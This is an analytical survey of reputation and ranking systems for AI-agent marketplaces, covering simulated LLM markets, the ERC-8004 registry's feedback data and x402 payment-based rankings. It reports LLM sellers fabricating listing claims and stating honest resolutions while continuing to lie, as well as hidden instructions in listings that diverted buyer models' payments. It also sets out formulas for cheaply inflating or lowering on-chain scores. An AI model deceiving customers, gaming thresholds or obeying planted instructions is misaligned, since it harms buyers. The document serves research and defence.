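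Restraint measures how far fabrication fell, so a restraint of 0.57 is a drop of 57 percentage points. When a version of the note stayed in the seller's memory, restraint was 0.57 ± 0.03 and 0.62 ± 0.04 for the two open models, and 0.17 ± 0.04 and 0.34 ± 0.04 for the two closed ones (95 per cent confidence intervals over repeated draws of the market). Without the memory, sellers went back to fabricating as soon as their reputation recovered.

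But the penalty did almost nothing by itself. Fabrication was about the same in versions B and C, so the models kept lying even as their reputation and sales fell over several rounds. Results improved only with the SPARC note, which told the seller that "whatever you CHANGED in your last listing is hurting you" and to reverse the change.

Yang and colleagues describe the result as self-interested honesty rather than obedience. Their evidence doesn't settle this, because the SPARC note contains an instruction to undo the last change and the neutral note doesn't. They also report that a version of the note shown every round made sellers honest even when lying carried no penalty, which suggests the text alone can have this effect. A better test would send the SPARC note, on the same schedule, to sellers whose reputation hadn't fallen.

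The experiment also gives a second example of models saying one thing and doing another. In one condition, the sellers' instructions explained every round that unsupported claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer buyers. In 27 to 69 per cent of their explanations, the sellers then attributed a fall in reputation to their own false claims and resolved to remove them, yet the fabrication rate stayed near 0.5. With the SPARC note, they did so in 62 to 80 per cent of explanations, and the fabrication rate fell to between 0.06 and 0.31.

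### Cheating up to the limit

CARP's deadband is also a threshold, since a seller can lie a little without penalty if its complaint rate stays below 7.5 per cent. In theory, a calculating seller will lie just enough to reach that limit. Yang and colleagues computed that such a seller would mislead only about 2.3 per cent of buyers. The figure rises to 8.8 per cent if only 30 per cent of misled buyers complain, and to 12.5 per cent if the rate of mistaken complaints quadruples.

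The experimenters then told the models about the deadband, but not its value, and instructed them to fabricate as much as they could while staying below it. All four exceeded it, with fabrication rates between 0.47 and 0.77. Their reputations fell sharply, and they misled 24 to 35 per cent of buyers, doing about ten times as much harm as they would have by skilfully gaming the limit.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing how language models respond to a threshold. It doesn't cover the case where the seller knows the exact threshold, which should be much easier. The sellers also couldn't write a program to estimate the threshold from past results, as a deployed agent could.

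### Buyers who don't use the record

A bad record hurts a seller only if buyers act on it. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested this with GPT-5.1 on both sides of a market for expert services. Each customer has a problem that only the expert can identify as big or small, as when a driver takes a noisy car to a mechanic. A cheap treatment fixes only small problems, and an expensive one fixes both. Unless the rules forbid it, an expert can provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

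Four experts and four customers played 16 rounds. In some markets, customers could recognise each expert across rounds and so remember who had served them badly. In others, the experts' labels changed every round. The table shows how often experts gave the cheap treatment to a customer with a big problem. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), which used the same game.

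| Experts | Customers can't recognise them | Customers can recognise them |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, with no stated goal | 99.8% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise the joint payoff | 6.4% | 3.4% |

A record made GPT-5.1 slightly more honest when it had no stated goal, and made no difference when its goal was its own payoff. The goal mattered far more than the record. By contrast, honesty instructions had only a weak effect on Yang and colleagues' sellers, perhaps because those sellers were also told to win, whereas Erlei and Meub changed the goal itself.

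The selfish experts behaved as theory predicts. Everyone knew that the game would end after round 16, so an expert had no reason to be honest in the last round, and so none in the round before, and the same reasoning applied back to the start. People often cooperate anyway.

Customers who could recognise selfish experts earned a total of $55 over the 16 rounds, compared with $160 for those who couldn't. They would have earned $102 by staying out of the market. They looked mostly at the price, and kept going back to experts who had cheated them if the price was low enough. When the experts had no stated goal, recognition instead raised customers' earnings from $103 to $184. Each customer saw only its own history, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-5.1 would use a public score.

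In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) used public ratings and newer models as buyers (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4). Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 steps. One fraudster runs up to nine of the sellers as Sybil identities, each advertising poor cars as better ones in different words. A seller's reputation is the share of positive votes among its last ten. When an identity's reputation falls below 0.3, the fraudster replaces it with a new one that starts at 0.8.

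Even when nine of the twelve sellers were fraudulent, they took only 10 to 17 per cent of the revenue. When three were fraudulent, they took less than 5 per cent. The buyers protected themselves partly by buying less, as bids fell from about ten per step to six. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations, while the Sybil identities' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but the buyers didn't use this difference consistently. In a test with six fraudulent sellers and Gemini as the buyer, instructions to compare each price with the claimed quality and to check whether the seller's reputation fitted the description cut the fraudster's revenue share by about 30 per cent.

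The experiment is less informative about whitewashing. The researchers wrote the rule for switching identities, so it doesn't show whether a model would choose to switch. A starting reputation of 0.8 is also generous to newcomers. Karten and colleagues ran each condition only three times, and Gemini 3 Flash played all the sellers.

### How buyers read ratings, badges and fake reviews

Some buying agents have no fixed threshold and weigh what they see on the page. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* and randomly varied the ratings, review counts, prices, positions and labels of eight products. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured higher ratings, more reviews and an "Overall Pick" badge, and avoided products marked as sponsored, though the strength of these preferences varied a lot between models.

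The models were less reliable when ratings differed only slightly. When one of several otherwise identical products had a rating 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o chose a different product in 71.7 per cent of trials, Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7 per cent and GPT-4.1 in about 15 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Flash never did. A seller would therefore often gain nothing from an extra 0.1 stars with a buyer like GPT-4o, whereas a buyer using a hard threshold would never overlook the difference.

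But sellers can also influence such buyers through product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had another agent rewrite the descriptions using data on competitors' sales, without changing the products. A single rewrite raised the product's market share significantly in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the buyer.

Sellers can also invent praise. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, let simulated restaurants and contractors add false awards or made-up customer reviews to their descriptions. Other businesses spread fear about competitors or hid instructions aimed at the buyer's model. These tactics hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5 and mostly failed on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The smaller models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B paid more to businesses with fake credentials and reviews.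 Hidden instructions often diverted all payments by these two models and GPT-4o.

The more capable models did better here, but not in every test. When Yang and colleagues asked their four models to choose between an honest listing and the same listing with invented features added, the models picked the false listing at least 80 per cent of the time, and nearly always when it had several invented features. This isn't necessarily gullibility, since a buyer who can't check the features may be right to prefer the longer list. A buyer can recognise a false award if it is implausible, but a false claim such as "waterproof" looks like any other product detail.

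Bansal and colleagues also found that buyers accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, and almost never accepted the third. If buyers treat ratings in the same way, a seller needs only a good enough rating and a quick offer. The experiment didn't test this, because its market had no ratings that built up over time.

### Colluding on ratings

There is less evidence on whether language models would collude to raise their ratings. *SYLVA* (2026), which proposes a market for agents, lists attacks the market must block, including rings of accounts that call one another and post five-star ratings. It also considers a corrupt gateway that secretly raises the scores of sellers who pay it. These are attacks that designers worry about, and they don't show how models behave when left to themselves.

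*Internet 3.0* (2025) simulates a ring of agents whose behavior the researchers chose. Its five to ten members, slightly slower and riskier than average, preferentially call one another for 36 rounds. Of the rankings tested, the one based only on usage gave the ring the most weight. AgentRank-UC, which also takes competence into account, gave it much less, and the ring had almost no effect on a ranking based on competence alone. In a real market, someone would have to measure competence, and if the measurement relied on ratings, the ring could raise its measured competence too.

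Language-model sellers can collude in other settings. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied whether letting sellers talk to each other makes them more likely to collude on prices in auctions where both buyers and sellers make offers.

None of these markets let sellers trade ratings. In TruthMarketTwin, sellers could talk in the pressure conditions, but only buyers could rate. In *Agent Bazaar*, the fake identities all had one owner and the votes came from buyers. An experiment on collusive endorsement would have to let sellers buy from and rate one another, and publish a threshold that buyers enforce. The researchers could move the threshold between runs and see whether the sellers who began trading ratings were those just below it.

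## Measurement: feedback on the ERC-8004 agent registry

Anyone with a wallet can try any trick they think of on ERC-8004, whereas sellers in a simulated market can use only the tricks its researchers allow. The ERC-8004 records also stay public. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the registries' launch in early 2026 until 13 May. Each feedback record gives the rater's address, the agent rated, the time and the number given, but not whether the service was any good, so researchers have to infer gaming from patterns in who rated whom.

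| Blockchain | Registered agents | Rated agents | Feedback records | Reviewers | Records per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 1,559 | 3,058 | 618 | 4.9 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4,310 | 29,444 | 76 | 387.4 |
| Base | 50,985 | 28,592 | 122,798 | 3,073 | 40.0 |
| Total | 173,473 | 34,461 | 155,300 | | |

Most of the agents seem to be placeholders. Only 3 per cent on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. About 49,000 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain, share almost the same one-line description of a trading agent. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a registration file, so a customer couldn't have learned from the registry what they sold. The fact that they still received ratings is an early sign that many ratings don't come from customers.

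### What the contract checks

The contract rejects ratings from an agent's owner and authorised operators, but otherwise checks little more than the size of the number, which can be as large as 10³⁸. The ban applies to addresses, not people, so an owner can open another wallet, send it a few cents for fees and give their own agent a high rating from there.

Early drafts of ERC-8004 on Ethereum's proposals site required the seller to authorise feedback. This did little against false praise, because a seller could authorise its friends, but it would have stopped a rival who had never been a customer from posting a bad rating. Dropping the requirement made false bad ratings easier to post, but it also means a seller can no longer block an unhappy customer's feedback by withholding permission.

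Whoever reads the data has to work out the rest, including what each number measures, whether the reviewer was ever a customer, and which reviewers are really the same person. The function that returns an average requires a list of reviewers, which pushes buyers to choose whom they believe. Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation for a programming library, gives Sybil attacks and spam as the reason for this requirement. But a buyer can easily meet it without choosing anybody, because another function lists everyone who has rated an agent, and the buyer can pass that whole list to the first function. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, used these two functions to collect the scores of 10,000 agents.

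### What it costs to reach a threshold

Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and an attacker wants the average to be τ. After one more rating x, the new average is (nm + x)/(n + 1). Setting this equal to τ gives the rating the attacker needs:

x = (n + 1)τ − nm

With 20 ratings averaging 80 and a threshold of 90, the attacker needs x = 21 × 90 − 20 × 80 = 290. The contract accepts a rating of 290, so one record is enough. The same formula gives the rating needed to lower an average. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. The attacker needs a bigger number when the agent has more honest ratings, but sending it costs no more.

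A buyer can defend against this by capping ratings at 100. The attacker then needs several top ratings, and the number is

k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ), rounded up

Raising the same agent's score from 80 to 90 takes 20 × 10/10 = 20 ratings. Xiong and colleagues put the median fee for posting one record at $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum, so the 20 ratings cost about five cents on Base or $1.10 on Ethereum. Each further point takes more ratings as the score nears the cap. Getting from 80 to 95 would take 60 ratings and getting from 80 to 99 would take 380, but 380 ratings would still cost only about a dollar on Base.

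On each of the three blockchains, the median agent needs only one rating of 100 to reach an average of 90, and between 68 and 88 per cent of agents need five or fewer. At a threshold of 95, more than 60 per cent need five or fewer. These figures cover only ratings that appear to use a scale from 0 to 100. They are low mostly because agents have few ratings. By the formula, one rating of 100 is enough for an agent with n ratings averaging m only if n(90 − m) is at most 10, as with a single rating of 80 or two of 85, and the average rated agent on Ethereum has two feedback records.

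### Mean or median

A plain average has a breakdown point of zero, so an attacker who controls a tiny share of the records can move the score anywhere. The median's breakdown point is 50 per cent, so Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or an average that ignores the extremes. To show how much this would help, the table gives the number of ratings an attacker has to post against an agent with 20 identical ratings.

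| Rule | To raise a score of 80 to 90 | To push a score of 93 below 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no cap | 1 | 1 |
| Average, ratings capped between 0 and 100 | 20 | 1 |
| Median | 20 | 20 |

The median protects a good seller from false blame, since a single rating of zero would lower a capped average from 93 to 88.6 but leave the median at 93. Against false praise, the median is no better than the capped average, and in one way it is worse, because 21 fake ratings of 100 raise it to 100, a score the capped average can never reach once the record contains an 80. An attacker needs about half the records to control the median, but that is a strong defence only when records are plentiful or expensive, and here they are neither.

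There is little evidence that anyone has used a single extreme rating to manipulate an average. Of the 764 ratings above 100 on Base, 730 carried the tag "revenues" and seem to be reports of income. According to SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, smart contracts can't easily add up what an agent has earned, so the services that handle its payments publish the total as a feedback record. These records can inflate an average unintentionally. If the agent with 20 ratings of 80 received one revenue report of 1,621, about the median for ratings above 100, its unfiltered average would rise to 153.

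### Four conditions for a score worth trusting

Xiong and colleagues list four conditions a score must meet before a buyer can rely on it when someone may be trying to manipulate it.

1. Commensurability: the ratings in the average measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. Robustness: a minority of hostile ratings can't move the score wherever they like.
3. Groundedness: each rating reflects a real interaction that others can verify.
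4. Economic soundness: manipulating the score costs more than the manipulation can earn.

The registry fails the first because reviewers use the rating field for many different things. On Base, 2,946 records tagged "trade" all have the value 0, and 957 tagged "miner-vouch" all have the value 1. On a scale of 0 to 100, an agent that every miner vouches for would score 1. Using only records with the same tag doesn't solve this. The 19 Ethereum records tagged "review" have a median of 4 and an upper quartile of 86, apparently because some reviewers mark out of 5 and others out of 100.

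An agent's quality should be much the same on every blockchain where it is registered, so its scores should be similar if they reflect quality. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.05. However, nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which weakens this evidence because it leaves little variation to compare.

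The two formulas show that an unfiltered average fails the second condition. Evidence for the third is mostly missing. A reviewer may attach a file with a payment receipt or a reference to a task, but 98.7 per cent of records on Ethereum, 99.3 per cent on Base and all 29,444 on BNB Smart Chain had neither.

Some reviewers might have been customers who didn't attach a receipt, so Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments. Because x402 payments aren't labelled on the blockchain, they counted any transfer of USDC, a token worth a dollar, that used the same kind of signed authorisation. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers on Base had ever made such a transfer to anyone, and those reviewers wrote 5.1 per cent of the feedback.

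The test accepts reviewers who paid someone other than the agent they rated, but it misses customers who paid in another way or from another wallet. On Ethereum's developer forum, one participant describes companies whose agents pay through a regulated custodian, so the custodian's key signs the payment and the agent's address never appears as the payer. Such customers are probably rare among the reviewers in this data, but some of the 94.9 per cent of feedback from addresses without payment history could still be honest.

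For the fourth condition, Xiong and colleagues compared the $0.0027 cost of a rating with what agents on Base had earned. Among agents to which they could attribute at least one payment, median earnings were $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of a rating, and mean earnings were $16.74. True earnings are higher because these figures exclude payments into shared wallets and payments through an escrow service.

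The ratio is weak evidence about the incentive to cheat, because an attacker gains the profit on future sales, not the revenue from past ones. Even 70 cents over about three months would hardly be worth the time it takes to set up the wallets. The payments also don't show that any buyer looked at a score before paying. Xiong and colleagues did not measure harm to buyers, and they leave open whether manipulated scores cause financial losses. The data show that scores are cheap to fake, but not that anyone has profited from faking them.

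### Following the money to the reviewers

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay the fee for posting a rating, and somebody has to send it that currency. Xiong and colleagues used this to look for Sybil identities.

1. For each reviewer, they found the address that first sent it the blockchain's currency.
2. They put reviewers with the same first funder in one group. If one reviewer had funded another, both joined the group of whoever funded the first.
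3. They merged groups across the three blockchains when the same address had funded reviewers on more than one.
4. They ignored funders that were smart contracts, which often serve many unrelated users.

They then removed all feedback from reviewers flagged in this way and calculated each agent's score again.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Feedback flagged | Rated agents with some flagged feedback | Rated agents left with no feedback |
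|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 41.4% | 26.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 96.3% | 81.4% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 92.6% | 96.2% | 86.8% |

The method could flag innocent people. If two strangers buy a little ether on the same exchange and withdraw it to new wallets, they could end up in the same group, because exchanges often pay withdrawals from ordinary wallets, which the method counts as funders. Xiong and colleagues describe no step that removes exchange wallets. A platform that gave each new user a few cents for fees would also make all its users look like one person.

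On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 records about only 312 agents, which is about three quarters of all feedback there. Of those records, 73.2 per cent gave a score of exactly 70, and the group posted 6,295 in its busiest 24 hours. Unrelated users of the same exchange wouldn't behave like this, so the possibility that a shared funder is an exchange can't change the results much on this chain.

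The Ethereum data are much less clear. The shares in the table imply that about 454 flagged reviewers wrote about 1,265 records, fewer than three each, while the roughly 164 unflagged reviewers wrote about eleven each. Some flagged groups do look suspicious, such as nine reviewers with one funder who posted 90 records about three agents, mostly scores of 100. But ordinary customers would also tend to rate an agent once or twice from a wallet funded by an exchange.

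The few records that come with evidence are also suspect. All 40 Ethereum records with a receipt or a task reference came from flagged reviewers, as did 713 of the 770 Base records with a receipt. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a receipt doesn't show whether feedback is genuine, because reviewers can write anything in that field.

But the paper's appendix shows that 669 of the 770 Base receipts point to payments that took place. Only 101 don't, so at least 612 of the 713 flagged records have a real payment behind them. Nearly all of those payments went into one shared escrow contract, which hides the eventual seller. The records could come from owners buying from themselves or from real customers whose wallets had a common source of funds, and the funding data can't show which.

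A simple check would be to run the method on wallets unconnected to the registry. If it flagged half of them, much of the 73.5 per cent on Ethereum would be an artefact. Removing known exchange addresses and counting again would also help.

The method also misses cheats, because an owner can fund each wallet from a different exchange or through a smart contract. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each posted ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets made no transactions afterwards. Xiong and colleagues found this group only by tracing contract-funded reviewers separately. The flagged shares are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on Sybil activity, and I expect operators to change how they fund wallets once buyers start to filter on it.

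### Inflated on one blockchain, lowered on another

When an agent had some flagged and some unflagged feedback, Xiong and colleagues measured the shift in its score as

Δ = displayed score − score without flagged feedback

Δ is positive where the flagged reviewers had inflated the score and negative where they had lowered it. The median was +11.0 points on Ethereum, −9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and −0.2 on Base. An Ethereum agent that displayed 91, for example, would typically drop to 80 without the flagged ratings. These medians cover only 164 agents on Ethereum, 154 on BNB Smart Chain and 2,677 on Base. Most of the affected agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base were left out because they had no other feedback to compare with.

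The flagged feedback on Ethereum looks like false praise. Among agents with a working registration file and a listed service, 81 per cent had some flagged feedback, and the median inflation was 15.9 points. Among agents with no registration file, 8.8 per cent had flagged feedback. Xiong and colleagues suggest that attackers chose the agents that buyers were most likely to hire. But the same pattern would appear if those agents had more real customers and the method flagged some of those customers by mistake.

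Indiscriminate rating explains the negative shift on BNB Smart Chain better than a campaign of false blame against competitors does. The largest group of wallets gave most agents a 70, which pulls down the score of any agent whose other ratings are higher. Whoever ran those wallets may have wanted to make the registry look busy.

The ratings also don't show the clustering just above a threshold that strategic classification predicts. They are concentrated at 100 on Ethereum and between 70 and 80 on BNB Smart Chain. Perhaps few buyers enforce a threshold, or perhaps fake ratings cost so little that manipulators have no reason to stop at a threshold such as 90.

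### A shared record rather than a finished score

Defenders of the registry can reply that these criticisms miss its purpose. The older draft on Ethereum's standards site describes the protocol's contribution as making signals public in a common format, with other parties expected to build reputation systems on top. CryptoSlate, a cryptocurrency news site, similarly described the January version as a shared stream of events from which marketplaces and insurers could compute their own scores. One participant on the developer forum called leaving enforcement out of the standard "a correct design choice".

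This is a good answer to the criticism of the average, because nobody has to use the average and different buyers need different scores. A buyer of port data cares whether the count was right, while a monitoring service cares whether the server responds. A single official formula would also give every attacker the same target.

A better formula does less to solve the lack of evidence, because it can ignore bad records but can't supply good ones. On Base, the filter left 86.8 per cent of rated agents with nothing to score. Xiong and colleagues also point out that the systems meant to judge the reviewers hardly exist yet. A few projects, such as Helixa on Base, compute their own scores, but these protect only the buyers who use them.

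### Six recommendations

Xiong and colleagues propose six changes, which they discussed with the standard's proposers but did not build or test. The last column gives a judgement of what each change would leave unsolved.

| Recommendation | Problem it addresses | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Define one test of whether an agent is live, and hide those that fail | Placeholders with ratings | A live agent can still be a bad one |
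| Give each tag a unit, a range and a direction, and add one official tag for overall ratings | Numbers that can't be compared | Reviewers can still lie on the right scale |
| Use a median or trimmed average, cap values, and limit each reviewer's influence | One record or one reviewer deciding the score | Many wallets can replace one reviewer |
| Tie each rating to a payment or task that others can verify | Ratings from people who were never customers | Owners can buy from themselves |
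| Make influence more expensive as more money depends on the score | Ratings that cost a fraction of a cent | Deposits need a referee |
| Provide a standard filter that groups reviewers by funder or verified identity | Sybil identities | False flags, and owners who hide the funding |

The first two would remove much of the accidental confusion with little effort. Limiting each reviewer's influence also seems sensible, because one reviewer on Base posted 1,181 records about a single agent.

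Requiring proof of interaction matters most, but it is difficult. To be useful, the proof must show that the reviewer paid the agent before rating it. At present, a payment often can't be matched to an agent because several agents share a wallet or the money passes through escrow. Customers who pay through a custodian would also fail the check unless the standard let them link the custodian's address to the one they review from.

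Even a perfect check for proof of payment wouldn't stop an owner from buying from itself. The port-data seller's owner could get 20 ratings by buying 20 counts at five cents each through other wallets. The dollar would come back to the owner, who would lose only the fees. Proof of payment therefore needs to involve a cost that doesn't return to the buyer, such as a platform's commission. Requiring proof would also reduce the number of ratings, at least at first, because it would exclude honest reviewers without receipts along with the fake ones. As a gentler first step, Xiong and colleagues suggest that the contract record whether feedback has supporting evidence and report the two kinds separately.

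Some developers want agents to put money at stake instead. AgentBond, a project on Ethereum's forum, asks agents to lock up funds before accepting work. If reviewers decide that the agent failed, the client gets the funds. This makes a bad job expensive for the agent, but it depends on two out of three reviewers judging honestly, and someone has to choose the reviewers.

Grouping reviewers by funder is the riskiest of the six to build into a standard. Researchers can tolerate some false flags in a statistic, but a contract that caps each group's influence would suppress feedback from real customers funded through the same exchange. *AgentValve* proposes a limit that doesn't require identifying fake identities. In its trust network, a group of identities can obtain no more than the capacity that honest agents have extended to it, however many identities it creates. This is the same kind of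 protection as maximum flow, and new sellers would presumably have the same difficulty getting started.

### Other counts, and the registry since May

Two other studies, Liu's dataset and *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* by Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), cover Ethereum alone. The second examines how ready the agents are to operate. Liu documents the first 10,000 agents, all registered within eight hours on launch day, and follows their feedback for about ten weeks. The 980 feedback records came from 197 addresses. One address wrote 645 of them, rating 576 different agents, and only 13 addresses rated more than one agent.

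Liu thinks that this concentration comes from automated services that check whether agents are online, and doesn't judge whether any of the feedback is dishonest. If Liu is right, a rating from a non-customer isn't always an attack, but the scores are no more useful. A monitor that gave 100 to every server that responded would lift a seller with wrong ship counts past a threshold of 90, without anyone intending to deceive. A shared-funder test could also miss such a monitor if it used a single address, because no other rater would share its funder.

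The counts agree well. Xiong and colleagues found 1,559 rated agents on Ethereum by 13 May, and OB-David's figures imply 1,652 with at least one client by 9 June. Only 35 of the 1,652 had more than four clients, so a handful of customers, honest or fake, would be enough to change the score of nearly every agent on Ethereum.

The registry has grown since. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin and Chen (2026) analysed 386,665 identities in June. An undated page on ASPERN, a commercial tracker, shows 941,317 registrations, 22 per cent of which have a readable description. The three totals may cover different sets of blockchains, so they don't give a precise growth rate. They also count identities, not feedback. Nobody seems to have repeated the analysis of reviewers on the newer data.

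The rules for feedback appear much the same as in May. In July, 0G Labs (2026) announced that the same production contracts were running on its blockchain, with the identity and reputation registries but no validation registry. In October, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards*, Ethereum's standards repository added drafts on group decisions among agents and on linking directory entries to blockchain records. Neither draft covers who may rate an agent or what evidence a reviewer must show.

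## Tests on payment records: ranking providers by who pays them

Posting a rating on ERC-8004 costs a fraction of a cent, and almost no ratings come with evidence of a purchase. A payment looks like better evidence because the payer gives up money. Several designs therefore treat each payment as an endorsement and rank sellers by who pays them. These designs need no reviewers, and x402 payments are already recorded on public blockchains, where anyone can read the payer, recipient, amount and time.

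The simplest ranking counts each seller's payments or adds up their value. The port-data seller's owner can inflate both measures by repeatedly sending five cents from one of its wallets to another and back. The only expense is the transaction fee, which the facilitator normally pays under x402.

### How much of the record is self-dealing

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made on Base from September 2025 to June 2026. They grouped wallets that shared an unusual funder or had matching custom-made addresses, then checked whether each payment reached anyone outside the payer's group.

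| Kind of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belong to the same linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Reaches someone outside any identified group | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of one another. In one of the internal groups, a funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments into one account, which returned 98 per cent of the money to the funder. This cost the funder about $6,900, or 0.02 cents per payment.

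Public indexes rank x402 services by the number of payments they complete, so a high count brings attention. When the dominant facilitator began charging a fee per payment on 1 January 2026, the number of payments began its largest sustained decline. Some of the groups were shutting down in the same weeks, so the fee may not explain the whole decline. But the timing is consistent with even a small cost deterring self-payment when the payer doesn't get the money back.

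The internal payments are harder to interpret. A company that holds wallets for its customers' agents could produce the same pattern, and a blockchain doesn't record whether anyone delivered a service. Ling and colleagues therefore call only the fictitious payments manufactured. If they clear every linked group supported by only one kind of evidence, fictitious and internal payments together still make up 72 per cent of the total, down from 85.

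Other analyses found similar results. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), written for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, examined $52.7 million of x402 payments on three blockchains. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. According to the research firm Four Pillars, a filter from the data company Artemis classed 64 per cent of transactions between November 2025 and February 2026 as "gamed", though Artemis keeps its method secret. Ranking providers by raw payment counts would mostly reward those who run the busiest wallets.

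### TraceRank

Shi and Joo (2025), in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, propose to weigh each payment by the reputation of the payer. Their method, TraceRank, gives some wallets a seed score based on outside information such as trading performance, social-media activity or ERC-8004 records. Everyone else starts at zero. The score of address i is

rᵢ = sᵢ + α · (w₁ᵢr₁ + w₂ᵢr₂ + … + wₙᵢrₙ)

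where sᵢ is the seed score, α is a number between 0 and 1, and wⱼᵢ is payer j's share of the total weight of payments to i. A payment of v dollars has the weight ln(1 + v), which shrinks as the payment ages.

Shi and Joo compare a spam service that takes $1 from each of 10,000 new wallets with a background-check service that takes a total of $5,000 from 50 experienced traders. The spam service receives more payments and more money, but it scores zero under TraceRank because its payers have no scores to pass on.

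That protection ends for an unseeded wallet once a scored wallet pays it, because it then has a score to pass on. Suppose α is 0.85 and a trader with a score of 1 sends money to one of the spam owner's wallets, which has no other income. The wallet now scores 0.85, and any service paid only by that wallet scores 0.72.

A bigger problem is that the shares wⱼᵢ add up to 1, so a service without a seed score gets α times the average score of its payers. Neither the number of payers nor the size of a lone payment affects the result. If the background-check service's 50 payers have an average score of 0.8, it scores 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. A new service whose only payment is one cent from the trader with a score of 1 gets 0.85 and ranks higher. Its owner could get that payment by promising the trader $10 in return.

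The trader can also pay a thousand services without weakening its endorsement of any of them. PageRank divides a page's vote among all the pages it links to, but TraceRank divides by the total the recipient receives.

Averaging also lets an attacker lower a rival's score. If the 50 traders each paid the background-check service $100 recently, the payments have a total weight of 50 × ln(101), or about 231. A $1 payment from an unknown wallet has a weight of 0.69, so 333 of them halve the service's score to 0.34. The attack costs $333, which goes to the rival. Payments from real customers with no seed score would have the same effect, so a service could fall in the ranking as it becomes popular with newcomers.

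Shi and Joo report no test of TraceRank on real or simulated payments and leave comparisons with other methods to future work. The weaknesses above follow from the formula. A version that added up payers' scores or set a minimum number of reputable payers might avoid the worst of them.

### AgentRank-UC

A payment, even from a reputable wallet, doesn't show whether the service was any good. AgentRank-UC, the ranking method in *Internet 3.0*, tries to include that information. It uses reports instead of payments. Each agent regularly reports how many times it called every other agent, how many calls succeeded, and their quality, speed, cost and risk. One PageRank-style calculation turns the call counts into a usage share x for each agent, and another turns the outcomes into a competence share y. The final score is proportional to

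xᵖ · y¹⁻ᵖ

where p sets the balance between the two. With p at one half, an agent with 16 per cent of usage and 4 per cent of competence does as well as one with 8 per cent of each, since the square root of 0.16 × 0.04 is 0.08.

Across three types of task in the paper's simulation, ranking agents by usage alone gave a clique of five to ten colluding agents 14 to 17 per cent of the total score. AgentRank-UC, which combines usage with competence, gave the clique 11 or 12 per cent, about a quarter less, and competence alone gave it 8 or 9 per cent. So adding usage to competence made the ranking easier to manipulate, and on two of the three types of task the combined ranking also picked slightly worse agents for the top ten.

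The clique faked calls but not outcomes. False reports of success would have raised its competence share too. The design includes signed reports, confirmation by the agent that received the call, and random audits of 1 to 5 per cent of caller-callee pairs. Within a clique, the confirming agent is an accomplice, so only the audits would help. The simulation didn't include audits.

The paper also proves a limit on how much a clique can gain if its share of competence stays the same, but the limit is loose. With an even balance and a damping factor of 0.85, the formula guarantees only that a clique of 10 among 100 agents, holding a tenth of the competence, gets less than 89 per cent of the total score.

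### Anduin: routes through other buyers

*Anduin*, a system from the research arm of Circle, which issues USDC, is the only one of the three to use real payment records and to estimate what an attack would cost. Its data cover 66 million x402 payments on 16 blockchains between March and August 2026. The payments totaled $6.1 million, and the median was one cent.

*Anduin* argues that ratings are too scarce to use, citing Xiong and colleagues for a total of fewer than 4,000. Xiong and colleagues actually counted 155,300 feedback records. *Anduin* may have confused reviewers with ratings, since the three blockchains in that study had 618, 76 and 3,073 reviewers, or 3,767 in all. It could also have used the total for Ethereum alone, which was 3,058. The correct figure weakens the argument about scarcity, but it doesn't make the ratings usable, because so few come with evidence of a purchase.

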